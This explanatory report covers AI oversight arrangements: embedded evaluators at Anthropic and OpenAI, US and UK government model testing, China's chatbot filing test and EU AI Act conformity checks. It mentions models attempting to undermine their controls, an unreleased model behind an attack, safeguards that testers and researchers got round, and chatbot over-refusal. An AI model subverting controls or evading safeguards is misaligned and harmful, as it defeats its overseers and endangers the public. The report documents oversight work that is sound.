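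A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without risk of a veto. Anthropic can require redactions of proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but Amodei ruled out redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

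METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August on a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. By the end of October its staff had held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As at OpenAI, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

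METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully judge the estimate themselves. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

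METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, which an ordinary company report would not do, but they still have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

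Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. In reply, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee either the full report or the missing information, which she called "highly commercially sensitive". She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

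### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI had already set out principles for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that these included time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct.

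Apollo and Transluce have published their own accounts of the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work METR and Goodfire will do. The table compares these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | "Employee-like" | Redaction of confidential material |
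| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour, monitoring data | Redaction of confidential material, possible delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | As above, and OpenAI must confirm remarks by staff that Apollo cannot verify itself |
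| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | As above for redaction and delay, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals | Redaction of confidential material, possible delay |

METR's work at OpenAI covers one reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run, so it has a better chance of finding something that OpenAI did not think to look for. The two have also agreed in principle to another study, which would examine the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models.

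Apollo's work is the closest of the four to an audit in the strict sense, because it will test stated claims and report conclusions. OpenAI claims that training did not encourage its models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will test these claims inside OpenAI for four months. They will publish two reports and list the questions they could not assess.

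Goodfire, by contrast, specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, which is a fair reading of the published description. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but outsiders should not treat its involvement as a check on OpenAI. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

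Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, receives no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

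The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype it never intended to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

### Critics of the agreements

Some critics object to placing auditors inside companies. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors who share an office with staff may come to think like them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, similarly worries about auditors making friends with staff at Friday drinks. But he argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none.

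It is hard to satisfy both demands, because an auditor who talks to engineers every day will learn more but find it more awkward to criticise them. The rule on staff remarks in Apollo's agreement poses another difficulty. If an engineer tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo must either establish it from other evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally before publishing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that Chiodo considers most valuable.

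Other critics mainly want OpenAI to do what Altman promised. AI safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of his pledge of "employee level" access. Transluce confirms that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thinks the company may be retreating from its promise.

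OpenAI could still keep that promise later. Transluce's pilot runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Apollo's pilot runs for four months. Once these pilots end, the assessors can continue only if OpenAI agrees. METR likewise needs Anthropic's consent, since no law requires the company to keep METR's staff in its offices.

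## Government testing before a model is released

In the United States and the United Kingdom, government testers need the developer's agreement to test advanced models, much as METR does. In China, a company must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public.

### CAISI's agreements with American developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small body within NIST. Its official name changed after the president's September 2026 order on terminology, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new name. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

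OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These three companies agreed to give the government new models before public release so that its scientists could look for security flaws. The announcement soon disappeared from a government website without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

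After a test, CAISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to fix anything and when to release the model. CAISI cannot demand a model from a company that has not signed an agreement with it. It needs no agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download, but it has to wait until the model is released, as it did with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre may still be testing models, but it has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

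### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a second testing process, run largely by security agencies and focused on hacking. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the following steps.

1. **The benchmark.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, working with other agencies, develop a classified way to measure how good a model is at hacking. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

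2. **The decision on coverage.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.

3. **Access.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

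4. **Trusted partners.** The government and the developer together choose organisations that will get the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

5. **Release.** The developer releases the model when it chooses. The order gives officials no power to stop it, and expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the period instead as a review before public release.

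The benchmark determines whether a model is covered, but sets no safety standard that a model must meet. If NSA staff found that a model could break into a power company's network, the order would not require the developer to do anything. The developer would still have strong reasons to take the finding seriously, as would the power company if it were one of the trusted partners.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the detailed framework for developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A White House official said the agencies had met the deadline, but the official would not disclose what was in the framework or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing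 AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

### The export controls on Anthropic

The order leaves other legal powers intact, and the government used one of them ten days later. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that the company needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered even foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

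A US company warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit those flaws, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

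On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners that wanted to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained new filters, which it said blocked the reported techniques 99.9% of the time. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic also said CAISI had stress-tested the filters. CAISI's test thus came just before the government let a product back on the market, though CAISI's agreements give it no role in such decisions.

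The legal basis for the controls is doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote access to software is not an export. It adds that Congress was considering a bill to bring such access under export controls. One of Anthropic's customers sued to have the directive struck down, but a later ruling could not undo the more than two weeks that both models were offline. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer announced that it was releasing new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main products overnight may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

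### AISI's testing in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

A cooperating developer gives AISI access to a model, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards turned down so that testers can see what the model can do. AISI's staff ask it questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, set it hacking tasks in simulated networks, and try to get round its safeguards. They give the developer their findings, and the developer decides what to change. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in this way, and published a joint report on each model after its release.

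AISI publishes more than CAISI now does, including research papers, results for some named models and its testing software, Inspect, which is free for anyone to use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. AISI had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took its experts about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Readers could see from this that safeguards were improving, but they could not tell which companies had made the two models, because the report did not name them.

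A developer can also give AISI a model late, because AISI cannot insist on earlier access. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the pledges it had made in Seoul. Google confirmed to Time magazine that it had given AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

The UK government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, and in November a minister said a law would make the voluntary agreements binding. By the end of 2025, the government had not introduced such a bill. A separate bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, would have required businesses that develop or use AI to allow audits by accredited third parties. It would not have given AISI any power to demand a model, and bills from individual members rarely become law. AISI therefore still relies on developers' consent, unlike the EU's AI Office,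 which has a legal power to evaluate the most advanced models.

### China's compulsory assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. In practice, this requirement applies to almost any public chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the process.

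1. **Assessment.** The provider tests its training data and its model, or hires someone to do so, and writes a report.

2. **Application.** It sends the report to the CAC's office in its province, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and other documents.

3. **Official checks.** Officials review the documents and put their own questions to the model.

4. **Decision.** If the provincial office is satisfied, the case goes to the national CAC. Services that succeed appear on a public list, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024. The CAC does not publish their test results.

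A company that builds its service on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets the test. It took effect in November 2025 and follows an earlier technical document, TC260-003, from February 2024. The "T" in its name marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but a provider that ignored it would be very unlikely to get its service filed. For the test, the provider writes three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each.

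| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a company is preparing to launch a chatbot. It draws 1,000 questions from the general bank, and reviewers accept 930 of the chatbot's answers, or 93%, which is enough to pass. The chatbot also passes on the questions it should refuse, refusing 288 of 300, or 96%. But it fails on the questions it should answer, because it refuses 18 of 300, or 6%, which is three more than allowed. The company loosens the filter, and wrongful refusals fall to 12, or 4%. But now the chatbot refuses only 282 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 94%, and fails on those instead.

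The third bank is a sensible addition, because without it a provider could pass the refusal test with a chatbot that refused nearly everything. The bank must include questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot cannot avoid sensitive topics and has to give acceptable answers about them.

Most of the test concerns content. The general bank must cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and the second is discrimination. The other three are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters most. Training data must also pass a check. Under TC260-003, people had to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96%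 of them acceptable.

None of the three banks measures whether a model can hack into a network or help someone make a weapon. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but it set no tests for them. A model could therefore pass despite being very good at hacking, and a harmless model could fail for speaking freely about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. CAISI and AISI may test those models if the company agrees.

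### Refusal of a filing as a sanction

The Interim Measures let authorities issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and other laws provide for fines. But the CAC's power over a new chatbot comes mainly from the rule that the provider cannot lawfully launch it until the filing is complete. Officials can withhold the filing without proving that the chatbot has harmed anyone, and the provider loses money every week it waits while its competitors gain users.

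This filing works like a licence, which requires the authorities' permission, although in Chinese administrative law a filing is only supposed to notify them. Other companies also help enforce it. Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, and told developers that such apps needed official approval.

An applicant may not find out why it failed. In July 2024 an employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and had to ask its peers and guess. It passed on its second attempt, but the process took months. An applicant that meets all the numerical requirements in the standard may still fail the officials' own questions.

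### How the systems compare

| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | AISI | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a test | Developer agrees | Developer agrees | Developer agrees | Planned launch of a public service |
| What testers look for | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Hacking ability | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Mostly unacceptable content |
| Who tests | Government | Government | Government | Provider, then government |
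| Published pass mark | None | None, and the threshold for coverage is classified | None | Yes |
| What is published | Little at present | Almost nothing | Some results, methods and software | The standard and a list of filed services |
| Power to block release | No | No | No | Yes |

China has the strongest enforcement and the clearest criteria, but its test covers little of what the other governments worry about most. Setting a pass mark is easier for content, because reviewers can accept or reject each answer. No agreed score marks the point at which a model is too good at hacking to release, so British and American testers report their findings and leave the release decision to the developer.

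### Criticism of the American system

The NSA director decides which models are covered, using a standard that the NSA helps to write. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes using research centres with long-standing government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, because they already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

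Supporters of the present arrangement could reply that the NSA director must consult other officials, and that a wrong decision does little harm when the process is voluntary. The second point holds if the NSA includes a harmless model by mistake, since the developer loses at most a few weeks. But if the NSA misses a dangerous model, nobody asks to examine it. The proposal would help with that, although the research centres depend on the Defense Department for their work and would be much more independent of developers than of the government. China's system concentrates power in a similar way, since the CAC oversees the committee that drafted the standard and also judges applicants, but outsiders can at least read the standard there.

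Secrecy has attracted more criticism. The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for documents about the framework and sued on 1 September to get them. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group complains that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The order does not give officials that power, though the export controls on Anthropic make the complaint easier to understand. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November it declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

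There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on questions they had seen, and a detailed list of hacking tasks could help attackers. But this does not justify hiding the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts or what happens to a company's confidential information. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified, so the White House is free to publish the rest.

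Secrecy also makes access uneven. The companies that can see the framework include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Officials did discuss open-source models with the companies, including Nvidia, whose chief executive champions such models. But Nvidia is one of the world's largest companies, and a start-up cannot prepare for a review without seeing its terms. The choice of trusted partners raises the same problem, because an organisation that gets a powerful model early can find and fix its own weaknesses before others do. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing these partners.

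Some critics also worry about CAISI's independence. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. ABC News reports fears that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders would have trouble noticing if the White House changed its findings.

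## Checks on high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Like China, the EU requires a check before some AI products go on sale, but it usually leaves the check to the company that made the product. The AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and a provider may need an outside assessment in only one of them, biometrics. AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, is subject to the rules for those products. None of these duties applies yet, because a 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them.

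### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

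A system on the Annex III list is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that ranks applicants would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the amended Act reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). To claim the exemption, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but no authority has to approve the claim first.

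### What the provider must prepare

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the product before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider that measures an impact ratio of 0.75 therefore cannot set its target at 0.7 after the test. But Article 9 gives no numerical thresholds, so the provider chooses the target itself.

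Articles 10 to 15 add requirements on data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. Most are just as general. Data must be "sufficiently representative", for example, and accuracy must reach an "appropriate" level, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use.

Anyone who later checks a high-risk system will read the technical documentation required by Article 11. It describes the system's purpose, design and data, and includes test logs and signed test reports. The provider must finish it before launch, keep it up to date, and hold it for authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

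Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data handling, record-keeping and changes to the product. Providers must also set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. The system is much like the one in ISO/IEC 42001, but the law specifies its contents.

### The two routes in Article 43

Article 43 offers two procedures. Under the first, internal control (Annex VI), the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own technical documentation to see whether the product meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation.

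In the second procedure, set out in Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The provider must give it the training and test data it needs. The notified body can demand more tests, and it runs its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can also inspect the trained model, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable means. Even this stricter procedure therefore starts with documents, and a notified body that finds them satisfactory may never run the system.

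| System | Procedure | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | Provider chooses Annex VI or VII | Optional |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | Annex VII | Compulsory |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | Annex VI | No |
| AI in lifts, toys, medical devices and similar products | The procedure in the product law | Depends on that law |
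| AI in cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery | Sectoral law, outside Article 43 | Depends on that law |

In the second row, if standards are missing, a provider can instead use common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission adopts itself. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

The third row could change without a new law. *Article 43*, as published online by the European Commission, allows the Commission to extend all or part of Annex VII to the other seven areas. The Commission must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. CV-ranking tools could therefore face outside assessment one day, but the Commission would first need evidence about self-assessments, which no one has yet had to carry out.

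### A CV-ranking tool from start to finish

Suppose a supplier has built its ranking tool on another company's language model and wants to launch it in early 2028, when the duties will apply. The supplier needs a written agreement with that company that gives it the information and technical access to do its checks. The Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable by fines.

The supplier decides in advance that no group's impact ratio may fall below 0.8. EU discrimination law has no fixed ratio, so the supplier has to justify the figure itself. The tool fails its first test with a ratio of 0.75. The supplier changes the tool and tests it on new applications from 100 men and 100 women. It shortlists 38 men and 33 women, a ratio of 0.87, and passes. Both test reports go into the technical documentation.

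Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability is harder because data protection law restricts the use of data about these traits. Article 4a lets the supplier use such data to test for bias if no other data would work, under conditions such as strict access controls and deletion afterwards.

The supplier then completes the three steps of internal control, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product, registers it in the EU database and starts selling. No outsider has seen the test reports, and the supplier may not have applied any harmonised standards, since Article 43 requires them for internal control only in biometrics.

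Employers that use the tool must tell applicants about it. A city council would also have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Most private employers would not need to do this assessment, because the requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some uses in credit and insurance.

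### A face recognition system from start to finish

Another company sells a system that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification. Data protection law must also permit this use, and it is far from certain that it does.

No harmonised standards are available yet for the requirements on the system itself, so as things stand the company would have to use Annex VII. It can choose any notified body designated under both the code for remote biometric identification and the code for AI that processes images and video.

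The company has set itself a limit of one false match per 100,000 visitors, and its tests meet that limit. The notified body asks for a breakdown by skin colour. The rate for visitors with darker skin is one in 10,000, which the overall figure did not show because they made up only 2% of the test photographs. If 5,000 such visitors attend each match, the system will wrongly flag one of them about every second match, compared with one every twenty matches at the company's limit.

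The notified body traces the problem to the training data and refuses the certificate. Under Annex VII, the company must retrain the system before applying again. The retrained system meets the limit for every group and gets its certificate. The system must still keep a log of its matches, and a stadium may not turn anyone away on the basis of a match until two trained people have separately confirmed it.

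If the company sells a version to the police for searching recorded footage, it cannot choose its assessor. The market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises products after sale, acts as the notified body. For police systems, this authority is usually the data protection authority. This keeps sensitive police work away from commercial assessors, but if the system goes wrong later, the authority will investigate a product it approved.

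### Changes to a system and expired certificates

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the supplier of the ranking tool replaces the underlying language model, and the new model scores applicants differently, the supplier probably has to repeat the assessment. The duty applies even if the modified system stays with its current user.

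Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not require a new assessment if the provider described them in advance in its documentation. This exception is sensible because such a system would otherwise need repeated reassessment, but it gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. For other changes, the notified body decides whether a new assessment is needed under the Annex VII procedure, while under internal control the provider decides, and its decision stands unless an authority disagrees.

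An employer that substantially modifies the ranking tool counts as its new provider and becomes responsible for assessing it. The original supplier must then help with documents and technical access. The supplier can avoid this duty to help by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but that is of little use if the product is already high-risk.

Certificates from notified bodies last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products. The notified body can renew a certificate after a reassessment, and it periodically audits the provider's quality management system while the certificate is valid. If the stadium system's certificate lapses, the company can no longer lawfully sell new copies under it, but the Act does not expressly require existing customers to switch theirs off.

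Internal control produces no certificate that could expire. The supplier of the ranking tool must keep monitoring the tool and updating its risk management, but has to repeat the formal assessment only if it substantially modifies the tool.

### How standards make the duties checkable

An assessor can do little with the word "appropriate", but a harmonised standard can specify which accuracy measures to use, how to choose test data, which groups to compare and what to record. The assessor can then look for a particular test and report whether the provider ran it properly. Providers will probably still choose some numbers themselves, because one standard has to cover products as different as exam-marking software and border control systems.

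The Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out that month. It had circulated as a draft called prEN 18286. The rest were still in development.

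The new standard should help suppliers set up the procedures that Article 17 requires. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers procedures, so an auditor cannot use it to decide whether an impact ratio of 0.75 is good enough. Makers of biometric systems cannot rely on it to assess their own systems, because that option depends on standards for the product requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Following the standard creates no presumption of compliance until the Official Journal cites it, and even then authorities can challenge a product that follows it.

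### Appointing the notified bodies

A testing or certification company that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own country. It must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of that provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and it may not do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. It also needs permanent access to staff who understand the relevant type of AI. The Commission and other member states have two weeks to object to the appointment if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it does not.

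These rules have applied since August 2025, but appointments have been so slow that lawmakers cited the late start of national assessment arrangements as a reason for the delay. The codes that define what each body may assess came only in July 2026, with the Omnibus. Makers of medical devices can use notified bodies that already know their industry, but makers of biometric systems have no equivalent and depend on new appointments under the AI Act.

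### The AI Omnibus

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026), delays the duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

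Systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. This exemption covers every copy of a product model, so if the supplier sells one copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

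Lawmakers did not touch the choice between internal control and a notified body for Annex III systems. They changed the checks on products more:

- The assessment of an AI product must now include the provider's quality management system, and the notified body's periodic audits apply too.
- A manufacturer that can avoid a notified body under product law, by following harmonised standards, keeps that option. But it must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.
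- A system that falls under both a product law in Section A of Annex I and Annex III follows the product law's procedure.
- Notified bodies for these products can assess AI if authorities have already checked their independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
- Machinery moves out of the Act's own assessment system. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

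The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people. By August 2027 the Commission must identify product laws that already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can lift the duplicate requirements.

The AI Office is now responsible for any required third-party assessment of a high-risk system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, though the Commission must hand the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays. The main duties on general-purpose models themselves have not changed.

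### Arguments about the delay

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: the standards and the national authorities were late, and starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive. A provider that designed its tests in 2026 might have had to redo them once the standards came out. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks, which use high-risk AI to judge borrowers, were pleased with the extra time.

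The case for delay is strongest for biometrics. Without standards, the maker of the stadium system needs a notified body, and if no suitable one exists, it cannot lawfully launch the system. The case is weaker for the ranking tool, whose supplier needs neither standards nor a notified body. Standards would make compliance cheaper and more predictable, but the supplier could already choose metrics, run tests and document the results. Lawmakers could have started with those duties and delayed only the ones that depended on missing institutions.

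The delay also leaves people whom these systems judge, such as rejected applicants, with only ordinary discrimination and data protection law to rely on for sixteen more months. Every tool launched in that time can benefit from the exemption for existing systems, so a supplier that was planning a 2028 launch now has a good reason to bring it forward.

Critics who think the Act asks too much are also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly give the EU more time. That is fair for Annex III, since providers will face nearly the same requirements later. It is less fair for the product rules, where the move of machinery and the narrower definition of safety components are substantive changes.

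The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are still missing. That puts pressure on the standards organisations, but the old dates were fixed too, and lawmakers postponed them less than a week before the duties were due to start.

### Enforcement

Market surveillance authorities in each member state do most of the supervision. Under Article 74 they can demand full access to a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can see source code only if they need it to judge compliance and if tests and checks based on the other material have proved insufficient. They can order a provider to fix a system, restrict its sale or take it off the market. The EU can therefore block a product like the ranking tool, but authorities would normally do so after the tool had already ranked many applicants.

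The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a ranking tool based on one of its models, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise a small firm's tool built on the same model. The AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

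Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also get a provider's documentation. Since the Omnibus, they have to request it through the market surveillance authority unless another law lets them ask the company directly. Otherwise, an equality body that suspects that a ranking tool discriminates has to wait for the market surveillance authority to respond.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines:

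| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
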